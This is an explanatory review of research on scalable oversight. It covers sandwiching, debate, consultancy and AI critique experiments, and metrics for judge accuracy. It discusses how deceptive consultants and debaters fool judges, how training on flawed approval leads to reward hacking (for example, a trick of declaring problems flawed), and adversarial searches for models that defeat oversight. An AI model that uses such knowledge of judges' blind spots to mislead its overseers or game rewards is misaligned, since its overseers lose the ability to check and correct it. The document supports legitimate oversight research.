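# Measuring progress on scalable oversight and testing oversight methods adversarially

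## What scalable oversight is and why success at it is hard to measure

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work their supervisors cannot fully check. Developers now steer language models largely by having people rate outputs and training the models to produce more of the kind that rates highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) call for supervision that stays reliable after models pass human-level performance, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Trębacz says in the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that people's ability to verify code has to grow as fast as AI's ability to produce it. Researchers have proposed many oversight methods, but it is surprisingly hard to find out whether any of them works.

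*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) illustrates the difficulty. It describes how Claude, the AI model of Sumner's employer, Anthropic, translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust in eleven days. The change added more than a million lines, which would take over eleven and a half days to read at one line per second without sleep. Sumner read some of the output himself, but for most of it he relied on a test suite with a million automatic checks and on other copies of Claude, which saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. These reviewers caught bugs in code that compiled cleanly and looked plausible.

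The *overseen model* is the one whose outputs are being judged, in this case the copies of Claude that wrote the code. The *judge* is the human or weaker model that gives the verdict. An *oversight protocol* is the procedure by which a supervisor, alone or with AI help, judges or rewards those outputs. *Ground truth* is the set of correct labels that an experimenter holds and the judge does not see. For Bun, it would be a complete list of the places where the new program misbehaves, which nobody has. The test suite covers part of it, but the overseen model worked until the tests passed, so passing them is no longer independent evidence that the program is correct.

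Ordinary companies face a milder form of the same problem. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software firm whose chief technology officer had set the goal of doubling output with AI. The load on each reviewer doubled, automated review soon covered more changes than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Another company, StrongDM, has gone further. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), its instructions to AI agents forbid human review of code. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the rate at which developers later reverted changes stayed flat, but we can't tell from that rate whether lighter human review did no harm or led to faults that nobody has noticed yet.

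In these cases the reviewers are short of time. The post *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that this is the more central application of oversight methods, because people would eventually understand any single action of the AI but don't have time to study them all. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, likewise expect volume to overwhelm reviewers long before AI output passes expert understanding. A judge can also lack the ability to evaluate an output, however much time they have. Experimenters can give reviewers enough time to check a small sample of outputs, but they can't supply a skill that no expert has.

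### Rewarding a model and checking its work

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) distinguish two uses of oversight. When used in training, oversight should make honesty the policy that earns the most reward, and its verdicts change the model. When used afterwards to check outputs, it should catch a model that says something false or does something bad, but its verdicts decide only whether a given output is accepted.

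A measure that suits one use can mislead about the other. Suppose a model submits 1,000 patches, small changes to a program, of which 900 are correct and 100 faulty, and three invented judges review them:

| Judge | Faulty patches approved | Correct patches rejected | Accuracy | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, approves everything | 100 | 0 | 90% | no rejections |
| B, suspicious | 0 | 150 | 85% | 40% |
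| C, sparing | 60 | 10 | 93% | 80% |

Judge C has the highest accuracy and Judge B the lowest, but B looks like the best source of rewards. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) explain why in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Approving a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Judge A is 90% accurate but useless for training, because it gives every patch the same reward, so the model has nothing to learn from.

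For a reviewer that engineers have to live with, the order changes again. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, the written account of OpenAI's automated code reviewer, report that the team deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, since engineers bypass a noisy tool. Their rule is that a comment should save more than it costs. Applied to B, where 40% of complaints are right, the condition is

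0.4 × (damage prevented) > (cost of checking the complaint) + 0.6 × (cost of a false alarm).

B will often fail it for small bugs but pass easily for sabotage or a serious security hole, so the right balance of errors depends on the stakes as well as on the use. Trębacz and colleagues accept over-sensitive checks for supplying training rewards, and warn that using one verifier for both purposes risks failing at both.

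A subtler problem is that training changes the kind of outputs on which the judge was measured. Judge C lets 60 faulty patches through when it is used as a gate. If C supplies the training rewards instead, it rewards those 60, and the model drifts towards whatever they have in common. C's 93% was then measured on a mix of patches that the trained model no longer produces. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, expect any training on human approval to concentrate the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Most published experiments stop before this training step. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested models that were instructed to argue but not trained to do so, and they call the resulting accuracy a proxy for a protocol's value as a training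 signal.

### The protocols that experiments compare

In *direct judgement*, the simplest arrangement, the judge sees the question, or the question and a proposed answer, and decides without help. Kenton and colleagues treat it as a baseline rather than a form of scalable oversight because it doesn't use the stronger model.

In *AI critique*, a model looks for flaws in the output, and the judge reads the output together with the critique. The reviewers in Sumner's project worked this way, as does OpenAI's reviewer, which automatically checks every proposed code change inside the company. OpenAI's use seems to conflict with Bodkin and colleagues' statement that they know of no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production, though their statement may still be true of debate.

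In *consultancy*, a single model advises the judge. The model receives one of the possible answers, right or wrong with equal probability, and argues for it while the judge may ask questions. Kenton and colleagues ran every question twice, once with the consultant arguing for the correct answer and once for the incorrect one.

In *open consultancy* the model picks the answer it will defend, which is closer to ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy. The judge's task is also easier, as long as the model tends to choose correctly.

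In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue against each other before the judge. The hope is that a model that lies will lose, because its opponent has an incentive to expose the lie. In the classic form, the models defend opposite answers. In the variant that Elasky and colleagues tested, one model proposes a solution and the other can agree or disagree with it.

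*Training a strong model on a weak model's labels* relies on labeled examples rather than argument. The weak model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and the strong model learns from those labels. Researchers then test whether the strong model just copies the weak model's errors or uses knowledge it already had to do better than the weak model.

### The measurement dilemma

An experimenter can score any of these only by comparing the judge's verdicts with known right answers. But if the experimenter knows the right answers, someone can already supervise the task without the protocol. The LessWrong author juan v concludes that studying scalable oversight directly on the tasks people care about is infeasible by definition, because nobody would know whether the system had achieved its goals.

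This problem arose with OpenAI's code reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues measured how many known bugs it found as they gave it more computation. Their test set contained only problems that people had already found, so when the reviewer raised a new objection, the test could not show whether it was a discovery or a false alarm. The test therefore could not measure the reviewer's performance where it may have outperformed humans.

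Hiring better experts does not always help. Bowkis and colleagues point to tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model's safety. They give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light and that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted. An experimenter in 1880 who treated expert agreement as ground truth would have scored any judge who doubted the aether as wrong.

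The dilemma is less severe when reviewers lack only time. Someone could draw fifty files at random from a million-line change, pay engineers to spend a week reviewing each, and compare their judgments with those from a less labour-intensive protocol. This would test whether the protocol saves labour, but not how well it handles work that those engineers would also misjudge.

Experimenters usually get around this problem by choosing a task with known answers, withholding them, and using a judge who could not reliably find them alone. The judge is then in roughly the position of people overseeing a system more capable than they are, except that the experimenters can check the verdict. One such design, *sandwiching*, uses a model whose ability lies between that of non-expert judges and that of experts. Other experiments use a model as the judge and put it at a disadvantage. Kenton and colleagues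 either hid from the judge an article that the debaters could read or chose a less capable model as the judge. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave a calculator to the overseen model but not to the judge. The resulting gap can be wide. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of a set of abstract puzzles by itself, while Gemini 3 Flash, which had to judge its answers, solved 12.5%.

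The choice of handicap affects the result. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debate beat direct judgement for most judges when the judge lacked the article, but helped little or not at all when the judge lacked only skill. That makes sense, because quoting the article gives the judge the missing information but not the ability to follow a proof. An experiment that hides a text may therefore overstate how well a protocol bridges a gap in reasoning. Whatever the handicap, a mechanism can be scored only in domains where ground truth exists, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues worry that it might do well only in those domains.

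### What a score leaves unsaid

A judge accuracy of 90% means little unless we also know the baseline, how hard the overseen model tried to mislead the judge, and how much more capable the model was than the judge.

The baseline has to include what the judge believed beforehand. In one version of the experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), GPT-5.2's accuracy as judge rose from 84.85% before debate to 90.40% after it. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the drop was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Comparisons between protocols can also mislead. Many experiments show that debate beats consultancy, but as Kenton and colleagues admit, consultancy with assigned answers is probably a weak comparison, because half the time the judge hears only the wrong side.

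Oversight methods need to be tested against hostile models because current models mostly tell the truth when left to choose. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol in which the model picks its answer freely and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer over 90% of the time, so this judge would score over 90% without exercising any oversight. The same judge would score zero against a model that always lied. Asking a model to argue for the wrong side partly solves this problem, but Kenton and colleagues caution that models trained to be honest may be bad at lying. A more severe test is *meta-level adversarial evaluation*, a deliberate search for models that make the oversight process fail.

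An oversight protocol that works on a slightly stronger model may fail on a much stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) expresses the gap in ability between overseer and overseen system in Elo points, the units of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means an expected ten wins for every loss. At a 400-point gap in general ability, the estimated success rate is 51.7% for debate and 9.4% for a simulated war game, and both rates fall further when the overseen system is stronger still. Experimenters therefore have to vary the gap and measure how quickly the success rate falls.

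## Assisted and unassisted accuracy

The most direct test of an oversight protocol is to give people a task that is too hard for them and measure how often they get it right with an AI assistant. Researchers compare this *assisted accuracy* with unaided accuracy on the same task. The test requires little more than a few participants and an answer key, but interpreting the result is harder because a person who simply copies a good assistant will also improve.

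### The sandwiching design

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues developed it into a research programme in 2022. In sandwiching, non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that is better at the task than they are but worse than experts.

Bowman and colleagues use an example from Cotra in which people with no medical training try to get a large language model to give only sound medical advice. The model has memorised far more medical research than any one clinician, but also a good deal of outdated research, debunked claims and uninformed social media posts. The participants can prompt the model, retrain it, or ask the same question in many ways and keep only the answers that stay consistent. They are not allowed to ask a doctor or consult the medical literature.

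The experts only score the result. If a doctor corrected a few answers during the experiment, the score would partly reflect the doctor's knowledge, and people supervising a model that knows more than any expert won't have that help. The non-experts decide for themselves when the model performs well enough to stop. The experts compare it with a model trained under their own careful supervision only after that. If it falls short, the researchers revise the oversight method and run the experiment again. They want a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, across many tasks, without feedback from the experts.

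The model has to have most of the knowledge the task requires but fail to use it reliably when simply asked. The non-experts could not elicit knowledge that the model lacked. If the model already answered as well as the experts, the non-experts could accept every answer and would learn nothing about oversight.

### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues tried a reduced version of this design on two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, and participants were at a disadvantage because many of these need specialised knowledge. QuALITY tests comprehension of short stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, so they could not finish the story.

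The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful in conversation. Participants could type anything into a chat window and could wipe the model's memory of the conversation. They then chose an answer and stated how confident they were. Five people worked on each task. Each answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it, so any skill they gained through practice would have made the model look less useful.

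| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person, unaided | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people voting, unaided | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people voting, each with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Confident answers count more heavily in the votes. For the "best of 20" rows, the model wrote out its reasoning twenty times. A second model, trained to predict which outputs people prefer, picked one of the twenty, and the first model then gave its answer.

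According to their notes, participants working on MMLU learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning. Some asked for definitions and individual facts before asking the whole question, so that a wrong answer from the model would not influence their thinking. Others asked about each option separately as a true-or-false question, clearing the model's memory in between, and looked for contradictions. On QuALITY, participants found it most useful to ask for a quotation, which they could then find in the story.

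The experiment left out several parts of Cotra's design. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. The interface also showed the correct answer after each question, so people could see which of their strategies worked. Bowman and colleagues concede that this removed one of the main difficulties of scalable oversight, which is recognising without feedback when a method is reliable enough to use. The feedback doesn't seem to have taught people much about the material, since accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

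Bowman and colleagues also dropped one of the five participants from each task. One had scored 84% on MMLU unaided and the other 89% on QuALITY, both better than the model, and sandwiching requires a model that outperforms the unaided participants. This design justifies the exclusions, but they leave four people per task and, as the researchers acknowledge, make it harder to observe cases where the assistant fails to help.

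The participants' confidence is more worrying than the exclusions. With the model's help, average accuracy on MMLU rose from 57% to 75%, but average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, so people went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. The four-person vote had maximum confidence on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions and was right on 81% of those, so about 16 of its 22 wrong answers had maximum confidence. A supervisor who rechecked only the answers below maximum confidence would have missed most of the mistakes.

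### Three comparisons

Let *U* be the accuracy of unaided people, *M* the accuracy of the model alone, *T* the accuracy of the team and *E* the accuracy of experts. Then

gain over the unaided person = *T* − *U*

gain over the model alone = *T* − *M*

share of the gap to experts closed = (*T* − *U*) / (*E* − *U*).

Suppose people score 57% unaided, the model scores 66%, the team scores 78% and experts score 90%. The team gains 21 points over unaided people and 12 over the model, and it closes 21/33, or 64%, of the gap between unaided people and experts.

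If the people instead accept every answer the model gives, the team scores 66%. It still gains 9 points over the unaided person and closes 27% of the gap to the experts, although nobody has supervised the model. Only the gain over the model alone falls to zero. An experiment that compares the team only with the unaided person therefore can't distinguish good oversight from automatic acceptance, and the more accurate the model is, the larger the gain from automatic acceptance.

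The four invented figures happen to match numbers in the MMLU results, but there they don't belong together, because 57% is the average for one person and 78% is the vote of four. Voting alone lifted unaided people from 57% to 66%. Anyone who subtracted 57 from 78 would credit the assistant with nine points that came from pooling opinions. Comparing like with like gives these figures:

| | MMLU, one person | MMLU, four voting | QuALITY, one person | QuALITY, four voting |
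|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over unaided people | 18.2 points | 12.0 points | 28.2 points | 36.0 points |
| Gain over the model's best result | 9.8 points | 12.4 points | 9.9 points | 19.1 points |
| Share of gap to experts closed | 55% | 50% | 63% | 83% |

The teams beat the model on both tasks, so they did more than copy it. But the size of that gain depends on how hard the experimenter tries to get good answers out of the model alone. One person's gain on MMLU would be 18 points instead of 10 if measured against the model's direct answers. The share of the gap closed is even less certain, because the 90% for MMLU is a guess at how a committee of experts would do. If experts would actually score 85%, the same person with the same assistant would have closed 65% of the gap.

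Even a real gain over the model doesn't prove that people can tell its good arguments from its bad ones, because a team can also gain by combining what the people know with what the model knows. People who know the answers to 43% of the questions and guess among four options on the rest would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25, or about 57%. If they instead copied a model that is right 66% of the time whenever they didn't know the answer, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.66, or about 81%. That is better than the invented team above, and they would achieve it without evaluating any of the model's arguments. The calculation is generous, because it assumes that people can tell when they know the answer and that the model does no worse on the questions they can't answer.

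The benefit from this rule shrinks as models improve. The same people would add about two points to the accuracy of a model that is right 95% of the time, and nothing to that of a model that knows everything they know.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspect that the rule explains part of the MMLU result. They obtained the original transcripts and found that participants wrote an average of 4.5 messages to the model on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. Each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer, and with 15% lower odds in a second dataset from the same team. If cross-examining the model had produced the gain, one might expect longer conversations to end in correct answers more often. But harder questions may also lead to longer conversations, so the pattern fits the rule but doesn't establish it.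 On QuALITY, the length of the conversation made no difference. The rule is a less natural explanation there because few people would know the answer to a question about a story they hadn't finished, though they could check the model's claims against the text.

### Help with finding flaws

A supervisor often has to find faults in a piece of work rather than pick one of four answers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) measured how much an assistant helps with this. They trained a model to summarise some aspect of a text and to point out faults in such summaries. They asked paid annotators to list every fault they could find in a summary. Half worked alone, and the other half saw up to eight criticisms written by the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

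Annotators with help reported about 50% more faults. They criticised 78% of the summaries the model had written, compared with 54% without help. They may have noticed more real faults or accepted more bad criticisms, and there was no answer key for accidental faults to check their answers against.

Saunders and colleagues had annotators write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a fault that was hard to detect, and record what the fault was. Other annotators found the planted fault 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time with a model's criticisms. The annotators who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether the other criticisms were fair. They accepted 73% of the criticisms from unaided annotators and 71% of those from assisted ones, so the model's help did not noticeably lower the quality of the criticisms.

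The number of invalid criticisms still went up, because there were more criticisms altogether. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. If the two percentages apply to the same criticisms, invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Whether the extra valid criticisms justify the extra invalid ones depends on how much harm a false alarm does. The annotators knew that their job was to find flaws, and every summary in this part of the experiment had one. The 45% is therefore a detection rate and doesn't measure how often the same people would wrongly reject a flawless summary.

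A model's help is also limited to the faults it puts into words. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models recognised flawed answers with how well they could explain the flaws. Larger models wrote better criticisms of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. But the researchers found no clear sign that the ability to explain a flaw was catching up with the ability to recognise one, so the larger models may still have had relevant knowledge that they did not pass on to the annotators.

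In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, used human feedback to train models to criticise code. These critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", even though most of those tasks did not involve code.

The critics also invented bugs, which can lead reviewers into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. When contractors worked with a critic, the pair caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer invented ones. The contractors' contribution had shifted from finding bugs to rejecting false alarms. An experimenter who counted only the real bugs found would have seen roughly no gain over the critic alone and concluded that the contractors were useless. Trębacz and colleagues' later rule for code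 review, that a comment should save more work than it creates, credits the contractors for removing false alarms.

Other results from the same project are weaker evidence. People preferred the critics' reviews of naturally occurring errors to human reviews in 63% of cases. OpenAI also reported that a second trainer preferred reviews written by a person using the critic to those by an unaided person more than 60% of the time. Both figures measure the preferences of people who had no complete list of the bugs, so a review could win because it included a plausible invented bug.

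### Over-reliance on the assistant

The contractors in that experiment could inspect the code that the critic flagged. Much of a model's output is harder for a non-expert to check, and people may then defer to it too readily. *Automation bias* is the habit of accepting a machine's solution without paying enough attention to contrary evidence, and *confirmation bias* is the wider tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Recchia and colleagues designed two experiments in which participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and were unlikely to have much knowledge that the model lacked.

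In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants gave a first answer unaided, questioned a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, then gave a final answer. The experimenters chose each person's questions so that the model had answered exactly three of the four correctly when asked directly beforehand. They also taught everyone the tricks that Bowman's participants had found useful, such as wiping the model's memory and asking again.

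Participants were 55% accurate unaided and 71% accurate with the model's help. The model's own answers were 75% accurate, so participants would have done better to accept them all. The difference was statistically significant. Reporting only the gain over unaided accuracy would make the result look like a success.

According to the published counts, the model's original answer was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and participants ended up with the right answer on 72 of those. To finish at 71% overall, they must also have abandoned the model's answer on about 100 of the 576 questions where it was right. Participants were therefore right only about 41% of the time when they departed from the model, and with two options, departing improves accuracy only if it is right more than half the time. They wrongly deferred to the model on 120 questions and wrongly rejected its answer on about 100,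 which suggests that their main problem was telling when the model was right, rather than deferring too much overall.

Human judgement also contributed little to some of the 72 successes. In 20, the model gave the correct answer during the conversation after giving the wrong one beforehand. In another 40, participants noticed contradictions in the model's answers, pieced together the correct answer from separate questions, or did both. Recchia and colleagues expect that looking for contradictions will fail against a model that deceives competently or one that is mistaken but consistent.

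Recchia and colleagues also tested whether part of the human skill could be transferred to the model. They showed GPT-3.5 a participant's conversation, told it to imitate that person's questioning, and gave it new questions on which it normally scored 75%. With the best participant's conversation as the example, it scored 84.9%. That participant's long exchanges had led the model to reconsider its first answer, and the researchers think the benefit came from the extra reasoning steps. An experimenter could get much the same effect without a person by having the model reason at length, which would raise the score that a team has to beat.

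Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation began, a simple form of debate meant to weaken confirmation bias. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned statistical tests showed no overall benefit. The arguments did help on questions the model had got wrong, which are the ones oversight is meant for. The researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated.

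The second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers worked through 48 questions on similar subjects, and each earned more than $800. For each question, they saw an answer and an explanation from GPT-4, then spent about twenty minutes searching the web without AI. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

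The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%. Neither did better than someone who had accepted GPT-4's answer without doing any research. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to help, so the experiment tested a poor form of assistance. More troublingly, both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after searching, even when it was wrong and even when a correct final answer earned a $15 bonus. Recchia and colleagues suggest that confirming any claim in the explanation made people surer of its conclusion. For example, a wrong legal argument can cite several real rules, and each rule that checks out makes the argument look sounder.

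Ten other people did the same searches without seeing the model's answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answer, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. The group is tiny, and the experimenters did not assign people to it at random. Still, the results show that a diligent searcher could find most of the answers, and that GPT-4's answer and the web together produced no better accuracy on average than either alone.

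### Whether people still add accuracy

Bowman's teams beat the model by about ten points in 2022, but the teams in the 2025 experiments did not beat it at all. Much of this difference is probably due to how accurate participants were without help. In 2022, the average person was as accurate as the model on MMLU when both answered directly, and each could answer some questions that the other could not. In the later experiments, participants began barely above chance.

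A review of 106 experiments on people working with AI (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024), summarised by Recchia and colleagues, found a similar pattern. The combination usually beat both the people and the AI when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. QuALITY is an exception. The model was more accurate than the unaided readers, but the teams still beat it comfortably, probably because the readers could look up a quotation in seconds. The freelancers could look things up too, but they had to find the right source and understand it.

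Recchia and colleagues used models that were well behind the best available by the time their paper appeared. A stronger model leaves less for a person to correct, but it may also explain itself better or write more useful questions for checking its work, so their figures can't be assumed to hold for current systems. They knew of no published test with human judges in which an oversight protocol did better than open consultancy, where the model picks the answer it defends, when the consultant was a modern frontier model.

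## Judge accuracy in debate and consultancy experiments

*Judge accuracy* is the share of questions on which the judge's verdict matches the ground truth. Most debate experiments use it as their measure of success, though Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that it is the wrong target. The experimenter puts the same questions to a judge under debate, under consultancy and without help, then compares the judge's accuracy in each condition. Some experiments have found a clear benefit from debate and others none. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in experimental setup, but judge accuracy also has to be used with care as a measure.

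### Accuracy, false positives and macro-F1

Suppose a model proposes 1,000 answers, 800 right and 200 wrong. A judge who approves every answer without reading it is 80% accurate. A judge who checks the answers, approving 650 of the right ones and rejecting 150 of the wrong ones, is also 80% accurate.

| | Approves everything | Checks the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 800 of 800 | 650 of 800 |
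| Wrong answers approved | 200 of 200 | 50 of 200 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 25% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that the judge approves. It is easy to confuse with the share of approvals that are mistaken, which for the careful judge is only 50 out of 700, or 7%.

*Macro-F1* takes both kinds of error into account. It treats right answers and wrong answers as two classes and scores the judge on each. Hits are answers that the judge correctly puts in the class, misses are answers that belong there but that the judge puts in the other class, and false alarms are answers that the judge puts there by mistake. Then

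F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms),

and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores. The careful judge scores 1,300/1,500, or 0.87, on right answers and 300/500, or 0.60, on wrong ones. The judge who approves everything scores 0.89 on right answers and zero on wrong ones. The average gives the 200 wrong answers as much weight as the 800 right ones.

That weighting suits training, where approving a wrong answer usually does more harm than rejecting a right one, especially if the mistaken approvals follow a pattern. Suppose a judge approves 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and that 10% consists of every wrong answer that uses a certain trick, such as declaring the problem flawed. A right answer earns an average reward of 0.9, but an answer with the trick earns 1, so training favours the trick. Mistaken rejections mostly slow learning, unless they also follow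 a pattern and teach the model to avoid some kind of good work.

Macro-F1 has a bias of its own. Take a set of answers of which half are right, and two judges who know nothing. One approves at random half the time and scores 0.50. The other approves at random 90% of the time and scores 0.40. An experimenter who saw only these scores might think that the first judge had a better protocol. The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) avoids this problem. If the judge approves *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones, and rejects *c* right answers and *d* wrong ones, then

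MCC = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*d* + *b*)(*d* + *c*)).

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge who guesses scores 0 on average, however often it approves. The careful judge in the table scores 0.49. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) chose this measure in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* partly because an uneven mix of right and wrong answers distorts it less than it distorts accuracy.

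When right and wrong answers are about equally common, plain accuracy works well. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 combinations of AI model and judging method on recordings of AI agents using phone apps, about half of which showed a success. A judge's accuracy and F1 predicted almost equally well whether it would rank the agents in the same order as human annotators, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.90. Its precision, the share of its approvals that were correct, did not predict this. Most early debate experiments were similarly balanced, because the judge chose between two answers or the consultant defended the right answer half the time, so that a judge who agreed with every consultant would score only 50%.

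### Earlier experiments, 2022 to 2024

The first tests with people were discouraging. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had human debaters argue before human judges about hard questions from QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories that Bowman and colleagues also used. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

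Julian Michael and colleagues got a better result from QuALITY a year later in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The debaters could read the story, but the human judges could not. Consultants defended the right answer half the time. Judges were 84% accurate with two human debaters and 74% accurate with one human consultant, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The researchers estimated that the best achievable score was 92.5%, so human debate came fairly close. Skill varied a lot between judges, and the best two made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them.

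Debate lost its advantage when AI models replaced the human experts. Judges were 78% accurate in AI debates and 80% accurate in AI consultancies. Michael and colleagues attribute the high consultancy score at least partly to the models being much worse than people at arguing convincingly for a wrong answer. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the judges' mistakes in human consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

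In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues ran similar tests with stronger language models as debaters, again with a text that the judge could not see. This time AI debate beat consultancy, both with human judges and with weaker models as judges. Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to win over the judge. Michael says of this result in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that judges became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning. In consultancy, by contrast, Recchia and colleagues report that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate.

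This contrast is among the more encouraging findings about debate. If judges become more accurate as both debaters become more persuasive, the extra skill must help honest arguments more than dishonest ones. But the test covered only one kind of task, in which a debater could often settle the question by finding the right passage in a story.

In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues widened the range of tasks to include mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, and used weaker language models as judges throughout. As the first section described, debate helped when the judge lacked the text and did little when the judge lacked only skill. They also ran *open debate*, in which one debater picks its answer and an opponent has to argue against it. Judges followed the first debater's choice less often than in open consultancy, and when that choice was correct, they did slightly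 worse than they would have without an opponent. Because the opponent has to argue against right answers too, open debate improves accuracy overall only if it helps judges reject enough wrong answers to make up for this loss.

None of these experiments changed the debaters' weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Arnesen, Rein and Michael changed them through self-play in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). In self-play, a model debates copies of itself, and training makes it more likely to produce winning arguments. They claim to be the first to show that such training makes judges more accurate. Radhakrishnan had tried in 2023 but found no significant improvement. Both projects used QuALITY and assigned each debater the wrong answer half the time.

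Arnesen and colleagues also introduced a tougher baseline called *double consultancy*. Recchia and colleagues note that it was the strongest baseline Arnesen and colleagues tried, and liken it to their own experiment, in which participants read an argument for each answer. Its strength makes sense if much of the benefit of debate comes from hearing both sides rather than from watching them answer each other. An experiment that compares debate only with single consultancy can't separate these two effects.

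### Hidden texts and assigned answers

Debate did best in experiments where the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't read. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text, which suggests that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence rather than better checking.

Parrish's experiments show that the distinction isn't always clear. Elasky and colleagues cite them as evidence about passages that the judge can see, while *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes them as short debates without full access to information. Both descriptions would fit judges who could open the story but couldn't finish reading it. The length of the debates may also have mattered, since they were short.

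Hiding a text from the judge imitates some real oversight problems fairly well. An engineer with an hour to review a million changed lines is much like a judge who hasn't read the story, and a critic who points to the faulty line gives the engineer most of the help they need. Hiding the text is a poor imitation of cases where the judge lacks skill rather than time.

The other design choice is whether the experimenter assigns the consultant's answer. In Michael's experiment, the judge was right in 60% of the human consultancies where the consultant was lying. If exactly half the consultants were lying, the overall score of 74% implies that the judge was right in about 88% of the honest ones. Now suppose that the consultants had chosen their own answers and had been right 90% of the time, and that the judges had behaved in the same way. Their accuracy would have been

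0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60% ≈ 85%.

That is slightly better than the 84% for human debate. Debate's ten-point advantage would have disappeared without any change in the judges' ability to detect a lie.

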